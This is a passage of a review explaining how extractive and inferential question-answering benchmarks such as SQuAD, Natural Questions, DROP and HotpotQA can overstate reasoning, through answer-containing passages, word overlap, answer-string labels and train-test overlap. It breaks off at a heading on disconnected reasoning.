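# Extractive and inferential question answering: what benchmarks measure when the passage contains the answer

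## Passages that contain the answer and passages that only support it

Question answering is a field of computer science that builds systems to answer questions put in ordinary language, usually with a name, date, number or short phrase. Researchers test these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. In many benchmarks the system also receives a passage to read. The system is now nearly always a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Whether a high score is evidence that the model reasons about what it reads depends on what the passage says. If the passage states the answer, the model may only have had to find it and copy it.

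Models also answer many questions without a passage, using what they learned in training. A single benchmark score can therefore mix the ability to find evidence, remember the answer and infer it.

### The parts of a retrieval system and their scores

Outside a benchmark, a system has to find the right passage itself. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from a collection and a language model answers with those passages in view. *Inferential Question Answering* (Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) tests the standard arrangement of a retriever, a reranker and a reader. The retriever searches the whole collection, often millions of passages, so it has to be fast. Older retrievers such as BM25 rank passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. Newer ones turn the question and each passage into lists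 of numbers and rank passages by how close the two lists are. The reranker then reorders the best candidates using a slower, more careful comparison. The reader, a language model, writes an answer from the top few passages. Some recent systems repeat this process several times, and *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that alternate between searching and reasoning.

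For the retriever the simplest score is Hit@k, the share of questions for which at least one right passage is among the first k. "Right" usually means a gold passage, one that the benchmark's makers marked as the evidence for that question. For the reranker the order matters more, and the common score is nDCG@10. In its simplest form it works like this:

DCG@10 = sum over positions i = 1 to 10 of (relevance of the passage at i) / log₂(i + 1)

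nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (DCG@10 of the best possible order)

A relevant passage in first place counts in full, and the same passage in third place counts half. A perfect ordering scores 1.

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used two scores that later benchmarks adopted. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system writes "monsoon trough", a disagreement that also occurred among the human annotators. Exact match is zero. Both of the system's words are in the reference, so precision is 1. They cover two of the reference's four words, not counting "the", so recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

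Neither score depends on how the reader reached its answer. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* that accuracy for a whole RAG system does not distinguish between a retriever that did not find the passages and a reader that did not use them. They also asked models to cite the lines behind each answer. In one long-text test with two planted pieces of evidence, GPT-OSS-120B answered 28% of questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited the right lines for only 8%. The model may still have used lines it did not cite.

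### The footballer question

Extractive question answering selects the answer from the words of the passage, while inferential question answering derives an answer that the passage does not state. Mozafari and colleagues illustrate the difference by asking which footballer from the Spanish-speaking world has won the most titles. The answer is Lionel Messi. One passage states that Messi is the most decorated player, so it is an answer-containing passage. Another never names him but describes a player from Argentina who played for FC Barcelona, won the World Cup and received several Ballon d'Or awards. A reader can work out the answer from these facts, so this is an answer-supporting passage.

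The clues have to be specific enough to identify a single answer. Under the same scheme, a passage whose clues fit both Messi and Diego Maradona is only partially relevant, because a reader could reasonably answer with either.

The reader has to recognise the man from facts it already knows about him, because the clues do not compare trophy counts. *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) gives a clearer example, the question of who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009. The passage describes the 44th President of the United States, a Democrat born in Honolulu in 1961, and does not mention any prize. A reader that knew nothing about Barack Obama could not answer the question, however well it reasoned. The test therefore still depends on memory when the answer is left out of the passage, but the reader must remember the facts that link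 the clues to the answer rather than the answer itself. Arithmetic over a paragraph is also inference, but it relies far less on stored knowledge.

### Four meanings of "contains the answer"

In the loosest sense, a passage contains the answer when the answer's words appear in it. A computer can easily label passages this way with a string search, but the search can match passages that don't answer the question and miss ones that do. If the question is who holds the most titles and the answer is "Messi", the search matches a report that Messi moved to Paris in 2021. A search for "USA" misses a passage that says "United States of America".

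A stricter reading requires the passage to assert the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues distinguish answers that a passage entails from answers that it merely suggests, as in fill-in-the-blank tests. One of their questions asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the passage says that it "falls under gravity". The reader has to make the small inference that "under" indicates a cause here and not a location, but the text does assert the answer.

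Sometimes the answer is stated only across several pieces of text. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) gives the question "Where is Brittanee Drexel from?" One sentence of the news story mentions the mother of a 17-year-old student from Rochester, New York, and the next names the mother's daughter. Answering the question requires both sentences. When the pieces are in different articles, the retriever has to find all of them, and Hit@k can greatly overstate its performance. Banerjee and colleagues tested a retriever on MultiHop-RAG, whose questions about news articles each depend on two to four facts. The first ten results included at least one of the facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for 19%.

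Finally, the passages may answer only the intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues give the example of whether boiled seawater is drinkable. The useful document explains what happens to dissolved salt during boiling. It need not mention drinking, so the reader has to infer the answer.

Researchers do not always distinguish passages that contain the answer from passages that only support it. Mozafari and colleagues write that earlier reasoning datasets, including DROP, "still assume the presence of passages that explicitly contain the answer". This is wrong for a good part of DROP. In one example from *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the passage says that a painting sold for $16.3 million, well above its high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference in dollars. The answer, 4,300,000, does not appear in the text. BiDAF, an extractive system of the time, found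 the right sentence but returned "$16.3 million".

### Whether the answer is there, and whether the wording matches

Questions also differ in how closely their wording follows the passage. The painting question follows it closely, which makes the evidence easy to locate, but the answer cannot be copied from the passage. In other questions, the answer can be copied but the evidence is harder to locate. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) built *NoLiMa* because earlier long-text tests let models search for words that the question shared with the planted sentence. In an item of the NoLiMa type, the text says that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks which character cannot eat Brandade. The name "Stuart" is in the text, but the question shares no words with the sentence about him, so the reader has to know that Brandade contains fish.

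Crossing the two properties gives four cells. "Stated" here has the loosest of the four meanings: the answer's words stand in the passage.

| | Question's wording matches the passage | Question's wording does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer stated** | SQuAD: the answer is a span of a Wikipedia paragraph | NoLiMa: the answer is a name in the text, in a sentence that shares no key words with the question |
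| **Answer not stated** | DROP's arithmetic questions: the numbers are in the paragraph, the result is not | QUIT, the dataset of Mozafari and colleagues: clues that never name the answer |

The placements in the table are approximate. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked SQuAD's question writers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting, so the questions match the passage's wording only in comparison with those in the right-hand column. Only DROP's arithmetic questions fit their cell, since other DROP questions require the reader to choose between two places or people named in the passage.

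SQuAD and QUIT differ both in whether the passage contains the answer and in how many words it shares with the question. If a system does much worse on QUIT, either difference or both may be the cause. Results for BM25, which ranks passages by shared words, show how strong the effect of wording can be. Mozafari and colleagues ran it on the same test questions over two collections. It returned a useful passage in the first hundred results for 88.25% of questions when searching Wikipedia, but only 0.57% when searching QUIT. A large drop is expected, because QUIT's questions and passages share almost no words. The drop provides almost no evidence about whether a language model could reason from the clues once it had them. Comparing benchmarks in neighbouring cells, which differ in one of these two properties but not the other, separates the effects better, though those benchmarks also differ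 in passage length, subject and age.

### What it would mean for scores to be inflated

The claim that answer-containing passages inflate measured reasoning is often a loose complaint. A formula makes it testable. Let s be the share of a benchmark's questions that a reader can answer by finding matching wording and copying what stands next to it. Then:

score = s × (accuracy on copyable questions) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on the rest)

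Suppose 80% of a benchmark's questions are copyable (s = 0.8), and a model gets 95% of those and 40% of the others. Its score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84%. Reading that score as the model's accuracy at inference overstates its accuracy by 44 points. In general, the overstatement equals s times the difference between the two accuracies, so there is none for a model that does equally well on both kinds of question, even if nearly all of them are copyable.

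The same invented numbers show why progress is hard to interpret. Suppose a newer model scores 88%, a gain of four points. The gain could come entirely from the copyable questions, where a rise from 95% to 100% would make the model a slightly better copier, or entirely from the others, where a rise from 40% to 60% would be a real advance in inference.

Trischler and colleagues sorted 1,000 SQuAD questions by hand. They judged that a keyword search could do well on 39.8% of them, and that for another 34.3% a single sentence paraphrased the question. A further 11.9% required combining several sentences, and 8.6% required inference from incomplete information; the rest were ambiguous or had no proper answer. So s is about 0.40 for SQuAD, or about 0.74 if recognising a paraphrase counts as copying. The lower figure is probably too low, because they put any question that fitted two types into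 the harder one. For NewsQA, whose question writers saw only a headline and summary points, the corresponding figures are about 0.33 and 0.60.

An earlier count supports this. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) classified 100 fill-in-the-blank questions about CNN news stories. Exact word matching could answer 13 of them, 41 depended on paraphrase, 19 had partial clues, and only 2 needed more than one sentence. All these figures are people's judgements of what a question requires. They supply only one term of the formula, so supporting the claim also means measuring the two accuracies separately.

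Retrievers can have inflated scores too. While a reader's score is inflated when it can copy an answer instead of inferring it, a retriever's is inflated when the passages it must find resemble the question, because Hit@k then overstates how well it would find useful evidence that looks different. On the test questions for which BM25 failed, the newer retriever BGE found a useful passage among the first hundred for 94.33% of questions in Wikipedia and 30.23% in QUIT. In both collections, a passage counted as useful if a language model had answered correctly from it, so stricter labels for the clues don't explain the gap. These figures measure only retrieval, and a system with a weak retriever may still have a reader that handles clues well.

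Labels can also lower a retriever's score. If a benchmark accepts only passages that contain the answer's words, a retriever gets no credit for returning passages that together give strong evidence for the answer without stating it.

The share s also measures how often a shortcut is available, not how often a model takes it. A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning the question is meant to test. The best-known dispute about this comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis). Researchers found that a classifier that saw only the hypothesis still beat chance, so the datasets offered a shortcut. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that such a classifier got right and rewrote the context so that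 the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input could still use the context, even though the hypothesis strongly suggested the original label.

That study covered one model, RoBERTa-base, and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. It found that models may rely on such shortcuts after all, depending on the task and the data. The equivalent experiment for question answering is to edit a passage so that matching words and understanding the text lead to different answers, and see which the model gives.

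## SQuAD and Natural Questions: the answer is copied from the passage

Researchers ran that experiment on SQuAD in 2017. Its outcome owes a good deal to the way people wrote SQuAD's questions.

### Questions written with the paragraph in view

Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled 536 of the 10,000 top-ranked articles in English Wikipedia and kept the 23,215 paragraphs of at least 500 characters. They paid online crowdworkers to read each paragraph, write up to five questions about it and highlight the shortest span of text that answered each one. Each of SQuAD's 107,785 questions has such a span as its answer. For the questions set aside for tuning and testing systems, at least two more workers marked answers, so a system's answer can usually match any of several spans.

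Each SQuAD question needed an answer that could be highlighted in the passage, so the passage always contains the answer. This procedure also raises word overlap, because workers who have just read a paragraph tend to reuse its names and technical terms, even when told to avoid its wording. For example, the question "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" is paired with a paragraph containing the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." Apart from "Who", only the verb differs, so a system can find the answer by aligning the two sentences and matching "Who" to "Students".

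Many SQuAD questions don't closely match the wording of the passage. In a sample of 192 that Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled by hand, 64.1% had a different sentence structure from the passage, 33.3% used a synonym at a key point and 13.6% needed more than one sentence (a question could fall into several groups). Word overlap can identify a sentence, but a system must still choose the right phrase within it. A baseline that took its answer from the sentence sharing the most words with the question reached an F1 of 20%, compared with 51.0% for a simple trained model and 86.8% for people.

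### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. In one paragraph, Nikola Tesla's uncles raise money in January 1880 so that he can leave Gospić for Prague, and the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" A program changes the question to ask about something else, replacing Tesla with Tadakatsu and 1880 with 1881. It then picks a false answer of the right type, Chicago, and combines it with the changed question to make a statement. Crowdworkers fix the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the true answer. The added sentence is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." The answer is still Prague, but the added sentence shares "city" and "move" with the question, and the sentence about Prague has neither word.

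Across sixteen published systems, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. This is a worst case, because the program tried up to five such sentences for each question and kept the one that lowered the score most. With one sentence picked at random, the systems averaged about 47%, while human F1 fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%. The systems' drop of 29 points, compared with 3 for people, is strong evidence that the systems relied on matching words and often failed to check whom a sentence was about.

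Their earlier right answers did not necessarily all come from matching. A system may use several kinds of evidence at once, and a close decoy can be enough to change its answer. The weakness also came partly from training. According to *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), the trick does not easily fool systems that have trained on similar examples. SQuAD's own training questions included no such examples, so matching had rarely led a system to a wrong answer.

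### Removing the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested for a different shortcut by making either the question or the passage useless. They either paired each passage with a random question, or replaced the passage with random words and scattered the answers to several questions among them so that the system could still select an answer.

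QANet, one of the best systems of the time, had an F1 of 79.1% on SQuAD when given both the passage and the question, 14.8% with only the passage and 4.0% with only the question. On other benchmarks, removing part of the input lowered scores much less. In the Children's Book Test, which asks for a missing word in a story, another system correctly filled in 74.9% of missing names with the story and 50.6% without it. Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD was "unusually carefully-designed".

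The experiment shows that QANet needed both the question and the passage. Word matching also needs both, so the result is not evidence that QANet did more than match words. The 4.0% figure also comes from a system with little stored knowledge, and a current language model could probably answer many SQuAD questions without the passage.

### How many questions are easy

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) measured how often matching words leads to the answer in SQuAD's development set. For each question, they found the sentence in the paragraph that shared the most words with the question, ignoring very common words. That sentence contained the answer for 76.3% of questions, although the paragraphs averaged about five sentences. BiDAF, the extractive system that failed on DROP's painting question, had an F1 of 80.6% on these questions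 and 66.4% on the others.

These figures fit the inflation formula. If a question counts as copyable when its answer is in the most similar sentence, then s = 0.763, and:

0.763 × 80.6 + 0.237 × 66.4 = 77.2

BiDAF's overall score overstates its accuracy on the less copyable questions by 10.8 points. Whether the answer is in the best-matching sentence is a crude proxy for copyability. An answer in that sentence can still take some thought to pick out, and a question in the other group may match the second-best sentence almost as well.

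Sugawara and colleagues examined a second shortcut, the type of answer a question calls for. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system, and the passage contains only one date. BiDAF answered correctly from the word "When" alone. Across the dataset, its F1 was 25.0% with only the first two words of each question and 44.6% with the first four.

They then classed a question as hard if BiDAF scored zero when given only the question's first two words and the answer was outside the sentence most similar to the question. Only 15.7% of the questions qualified, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2%, 32 points below its overall score. That gap probably overstates how much the shortcuts inflate the overall score, because the hard questions were chosen partly for BiDAF's failure on them.

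Hand-labelling partly supported the split between easy and hard questions. Word matching was enough to answer 59.1% of the valid easy questions and 21.7% of the valid hard ones, while outside knowledge was necessary for 22.7% of the easy questions and 47.8% of the hard ones. These percentages are rough because each group had only 22 or 23 valid questions. The hard questions were no more likely to require combining sentences. SQuAD questions rarely require this, and even HotpotQA questions, which were meant to need two paragraphs, often need only one.

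All the systems in these experiments are now obsolete. But the 76.3% figure describes the questions, so a 2026 model can use the matching shortcut just as BiDAF could.

### SQuAD 2.0: questions the paragraph does not answer

In 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues traced the weaknesses to SQuAD's guarantee that the paragraph contains the answer. With that guarantee, a system can pick the span that seems most related to the question without checking that the text supports it. SQuAD 2.0 keeps the old questions and adds 53,775 that the paragraph does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these to look like the others and made sure each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, soon after, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. One crowdworker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty. The paragraph doesn't give it, so the system should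 abstain.

The best system tested had an F1 of 85.8% on the original SQuAD and 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0, where always abstaining would have scored 48.9%. People scored 91.2% and 89.5%, respectively. When systems or people gave wrong answers to unanswerable questions, about half of those answers exactly matched the plausible answers the crowdworkers had in mind.

SQuAD 2.0 requires a system to decide whether the passage states an answer, which is a stricter test than finding related words. Some of these decisions take a small inference. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 20% were unanswerable because of an antonym and 21% because of a swapped name, number or date. But when SQuAD 2.0 expects an answer, it is still a span to copy, so the dataset excludes questions whose answers the passage supports but doesn't state.

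In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues argued that a system can recognise the unanswerable questions added to SQuAD "with little reasoning". When they wrote in 2019, systems already outscored people on both versions of SQuAD.

### Natural Questions: real searches

Their own benchmark starts from queries that people typed into Google. They took queries of at least eight words that several users had sent within a short period, filtered them for likely questions, and kept those for which Google returned a Wikipedia page among its first five results. An annotator then worked through up to three steps:

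1. Decide from the wording alone whether the query is a good factual question.
2. Find the long answer, a single paragraph, table or list on the page with all the information needed to infer the answer.
3. Mark the short answer inside it, which can be one or more names or phrases, a yes or no, or nothing.

For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph about the actor's looks and the short answer is "jet-black".

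In the training data, annotators rejected 14% of the queries and found no answer on the page for another 37%. They marked a short span for 35%, yes or no for 1%, and only a long answer for the remaining 13%.

The people who typed the Natural Questions queries had not just read the page, so they could not borrow its wording. This reduces word overlap, though perhaps less than it seems, because a search engine had to return the page for the query before an annotator saw either. The answer is still in the passage because annotators had to find it there. They were told to mark no answer if the information was spread over many paragraphs, just as they would if the page did not contain it.

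Some answers still require a little inference. One query in Natural Questions asks whether you can make and receive calls in airplane mode. According to the passage, the setting suspends radio transmission and so disables Bluetooth, telephony and Wi-Fi. The annotator had to infer the answer "no" from this description because the word is not in the passage.

Retrieval results show the difference in overlap. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, compared BM25 with their own retriever, DPR, which uses the newer method of representing text as vectors, on the same Wikipedia passages. The table gives the share of questions for which the first 20 results contained the answer.

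| | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 68.8% | 59.1% |
| DPR | 63.2% | 78.4% |

Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that DPR did worse than BM25 on SQuAD because the questions share many words with their passages and because the training questions come from only about 500 articles. The second reason cannot explain why BM25 did better on SQuAD than on Natural Questions, since BM25 does not train on the questions. Many SQuAD questions are also vague without their paragraph, which should have made the right passage harder to find. This suggests that word overlap raised BM25's score on SQuAD, although the two benchmarks differ in other ways too.

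*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) had proposed that retrieval results depend on whether the question writers already knew the answer. Its learned retriever beat BM25 on three benchmarks whose writers did not know the answer, and lost on SQuAD and the quiz collection TriviaQA, whose writers did. DPR later beat BM25 on TriviaQA too, which left SQuAD as the only one of the five where BM25 still won. SQuAD was also the only one whose writers could see the evidence as they wrote their questions.

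### The answer-string rule

Natural Questions originally supplied the Wikipedia page with each question. Lee and colleagues made the open-domain version, in which the system must do its own search. They discarded the page and kept only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). This removed questions with only a long answer or no answer, so every remaining question has a short phrase that a program can look for.

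With the page gone, there is no gold passage attached to the question, and nobody can read millions of candidates. Karpukhin and colleagues let a string search decide which results were right:

1. Strip tables and lists from Wikipedia and cut the remaining text into blocks of 100 words, which gives 21,015,324 passages.
2. Have the retriever rank the passages for a question and take the first k, usually 20 or 100.
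3. Search these k passages for the words of any accepted answer.
4. Count the question as a success if at least one passage contains them.

Karpukhin and colleagues define success as retrieving "a span that answers the question", but they count passages that contain the answer. The share of successes, which they call top-k accuracy, is Hit@k with a string search in place of a judge. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) drops the stricter wording and defines a passage as relevant if it contains the answer's sequence of tokens. The rule is still in use in DSPy, a software library for building programs around language models, which includes a function that returns "True" if any retrieved passage contains any reference answer.

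An example from Lee and colleagues becomes a false positive under this rule. The question asks how many districts there are in Alabama, and the answer is "seven". A useful passage says that the state has seven congressional districts. Another says that Alabama is one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods. The string search finds "seven" in both, so a retriever that returned only the tax passage would get full credit. False matches like this become more likely as k grows, because 100 passages contain about 10,000 words and a small number such as "seven" is likely to appear in them.

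Another of their questions, about when *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down* came out, can produce a false negative. The reference answer is "November 1, 2016", but a passage might give the date as "1 November 2016". Programs usually lowercase text and remove punctuation before comparing it, which leaves "november 1 2016" and "1 november 2016". These still don't match, so the program counts the passage as useless. Alternative answers would help, but Natural Questions has only 1.2 per question on average, compared with 13.7 for TriviaQA.

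The rule can also reject a passage that supports the answer. If the question is how many senators each US state has, a passage saying that the 50 states share 100 senators equally is enough to work out the answer, but the rule rejects it because the word "two" does not appear. Researchers studying whether retrieved text is sufficient for an answer have since measured how often the rule errs.

The rule also affects training. DPR learns from one right passage and a set of wrong ones for each question, and its best version includes a wrong passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer string. A passage that shares the question's words and supports the answer without stating it can therefore be used as a wrong passage, which would train the retriever away from inferential evidence.

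To test whether choosing the right passages by string matching did any harm, Karpukhin and colleagues replaced gold passages with string-matched ones. Top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions fell only from 78.1% to 77.1%. But they also used string matching to measure both scores, so the comparison could not have revealed a bias introduced by string matching itself.

DPR's first 100 passages contained the answer string for 85.4% of the test questions, but the complete system's answer exactly matched a reference answer for 41.5%. The gap reflects passages that contain the string but don't support the answer, mistakes by the reader model, and correct answers worded differently from the reference.

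Earlier evaluations were stricter about whether the document supported the answer. NIST's *QA Judgments* describes the procedure at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Human assessors read each response together with its document, and strict scoring counted a correct answer as wrong if the document did not support it. Strict scoring would have caught the passage about food tax, but it requires a person to read every response. As a recent alternative, Zhang, Moschitti and Vu (2025), in *Retrieving Support to Rank Answers in Open-Domain Question Answering*, search with the question and a candidate answer together to find paragraphs that support that answer.

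### Questions and answers repeated from training

A system can also get these questions right without using a passage. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared the test and training questions of three benchmarks. In the open version of Natural Questions, 63.6% of test questions had an answer that also occurred in the training set. They checked 1,000 of the test questions by hand and found that 32.5% had a paraphrase in the training set with the same answer. Most pairs were nearly identical, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

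They then broke down the exact-match scores of several systems. FiD and DPR read retrieved passages, T5-11B and BART answer from stored knowledge, and the nearest-neighbour system repeats the answer to the most similar training question.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
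| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The nearest-neighbour system can only return answers it has stored, yet it scored slightly higher than BART. If we weight each column by its share of the questions, repeated questions account for about 86% of BART's correct answers, 71% of T5-11B's and 46% of FiD's. The overall scores of BART and T5-11B therefore largely measured memory of the training set.

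Repetition may not explain the whole drop from left to right. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are rarer among the new ones, so those questions may be harder anyway. Passages also made the largest relative difference in the last column, where FiD answered more than three times as many questions as T5-11B. Finding and reading the evidence clearly helped, though copying a span would have been enough to answer these questions.

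These systems date from 2020, and the count covers only overlap with each benchmark's own training set. Current language models are trained on far more text, so their overlap could be greater.

### ClapNQ: answers put together from several sentences

The open-domain version of Natural Questions leaves out the 13% of questions that have a long answer but no short one. *CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, January 2025) builds a benchmark from them. Annotators read passages of more than five sentences, selected the sentences relevant to the question, and wrote a concise answer from them. When the selected sentences were not next to each other, a second annotator checked or rewrote the answer. The final set includes only answers that went through both rounds, so it favours questions whose answer is scattered through the passage. It has 2,555 answerable and 2,391 unanswerable questions.

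One ClapNQ question asks for the story of the zombie version of the game *Call of Duty*. The reference answer joins the opening of the passage, about a world in 2065 facing climate change and new technologies, to its last sentence, about two game modes with zombies. It leaves out the sentences in between, on cooperative play and special activities, so no single span would match it. The answer-string rule doesn't work for such long answers, so ClapNQ has a gold passage for each answerable question.

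Answers composed in this way are still largely copied. They average 57 words, about a third of the length of the passage. Rosenthal and colleagues measured the overlap with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. On average, 94% of an answer's words appeared in the passage in the same order, and they call the answers "highly extractive". A model has to choose the relevant sentences and join them fluently, which is harder than picking out a name, but it seldom has to infer a fact that the passage doesn't state.

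The tested models often gave answers that the passage didn't support, or answered when they should have declined. Each unanswerable question was paired with a random passage from the Wikipedia page that came with the query. These questions are probably easier to recognise as unanswerable than those in SQuAD 2.0, because nobody made sure that the passage contained a plausible wrong answer.

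## HotpotQA: multi-step questions that one paragraph can often answer

In SQuAD and Natural Questions, each answer comes from a single passage. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) designed *HotpotQA* as a benchmark of multi-hop questions, each intended to require facts from two or more passages.

### Two gold paragraphs and eight distractors

Yang and colleagues started from the links in Wikipedia. When the opening paragraph of one article links to another article, the two are usually related in a way that a person can ask about. Crowdworkers read the opening paragraphs of both articles and wrote a question that drew on both. For example, to answer "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the reader has to learn from one paragraph that this is Thom Yorke and then find his birthday in the other. Yorke is the "bridge entity", and questions built this way, called bridge questions,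 make up about three quarters of the dataset.

The rest are comparison questions, for which the workers saw two articles from a list of similar things, such as two bands or two basketball players. Yang and colleagues noticed that a reader could answer a question like "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" from the Iron Maiden article alone, so they also asked for yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country.

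The dataset has 112,779 questions and two versions. In the distractor version, the system receives the two gold paragraphs shuffled with eight distractors found by a word-matching search on the question. In the full-wiki version, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all five million-plus Wikipedia articles. For testing, Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a trained model of the time did not answer correctly and with confidence.

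In a sample of 100 HotpotQA answers, only 6 were "yes" or "no". Nearly all the others were names, dates, numbers or short phrases, which a system can copy from one of the paragraphs. The dataset's value as a test of reasoning therefore depends on whether a system needs both paragraphs to know which phrase to copy. Yang and colleagues checked 100 test and development questions by hand and estimated that one paragraph was enough to answer about 6%.

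### The only animal in ten paragraphs

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) found that the true share was far higher. Their main example is a question about the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. According to one gold paragraph, the Lomako Forest Reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, protects the habitat of bonobos. The other describes the bonobo, "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee".

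The eight distractors describe a nature reserve in northern France, a town in Provence, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a national park in Guadeloupe and four more reserves and islands in the French Caribbean. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can ignore the reserve and find "pygmy chimpanzee" by looking for an animal with a former name. The search for distractors matched the words of the question, most of which describe the reserve. That is probably part of the reason it returned eight more places and no second animal.

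To test how far this shortcut goes, Min and colleagues trained a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, that processes each paragraph separately. For each paragraph, the model outputs an answer and an estimate of how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. The model cannot follow a bridge because it cannot use one paragraph to interpret another. It still reached an F1 of 67.08, compared with 69.76 for the best system on the public leaderboard. The small gap is approximate because the first score comes from the validation questions and the second from the hidden test set. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, beginning with the question word, the model still scored 52.13.

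People could also often answer with one gold paragraph missing. Graduate students in natural language processing scored 82.06 F1 on 200 bridge questions when given only the gold paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors. Another group, given all ten paragraphs, scored 87.37.

Min and colleagues then read 100 bridge questions together with their paragraphs and sorted them by what a reader needed.

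| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several hops | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? The distractors mention other universities. |
| Weak distractors | 35% | What government position did the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held one. |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? The company had one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary. |
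| Single step | 8% | When did Poison release "Shut Up, Make Love"? |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. The 35% with weak distractors might become real multi-hop questions if the distractors were stronger, but the 34% in the last two rows need only one paragraph whatever the distractors are, and that is still far above the estimate of 6%. The earlier sample also included comparison questions, but this difference cannot account for most of the gap. A likelier reason is that Yang and colleagues judged whether a question drew on both paragraphs, while Min and colleagues judged whether both were needed to answer it.

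### Harder distractors, true comparisons and all of Wikipedia

Replacing HotpotQA's weak distractors with stronger ones only partly prevents a model from answering questions from one paragraph. Min and colleagues took the 50 paragraphs that best matched each question and kept the eight that their one-paragraph model scored as most likely to contain an answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, but recovered to 60.10 when they trained it on distractors of the same kind. They also tried distractors about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, so that a bonobo would appear among other animals. F1 fell to 40.73 and recovered to 58.42 after retraining. Much of the original drop therefore came from the change in distractors, which the model could learn to handle without combining two paragraphs.

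Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. Using a set of rules, Min and colleagues classed 45% of them as always needing both paragraphs, as when the question is whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The one-paragraph model's F1 on these questions was 54.46, about what a coin toss between the two names would give. It scored only 56.16 on another 36%, which may need both paragraphs depending on what the first one says, and 70.54 on the 17% that one paragraph can settle.

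The model also did badly on the full-wiki version, with an F1 of 38.40 against 48.87 for the leading system. Wikipedia describes many animals, so the model can no longer find the answer by looking for the only animal mentioned. Most of the difficulty was in the search, though. The question about the reserve never mentions bonobos, so a search for its words misses the bonobo paragraph. Giving the model 500 retrieved paragraphs raised its F1 only to 39.12, but adding the two gold paragraphs to those 500 raised it to 53.12. Over all of Wikipedia the question does take two steps, but they may matter more for the retriever than for the reader, because the retriever can search for bonobos only after the first step has identified them.

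### Disconnected reasoning

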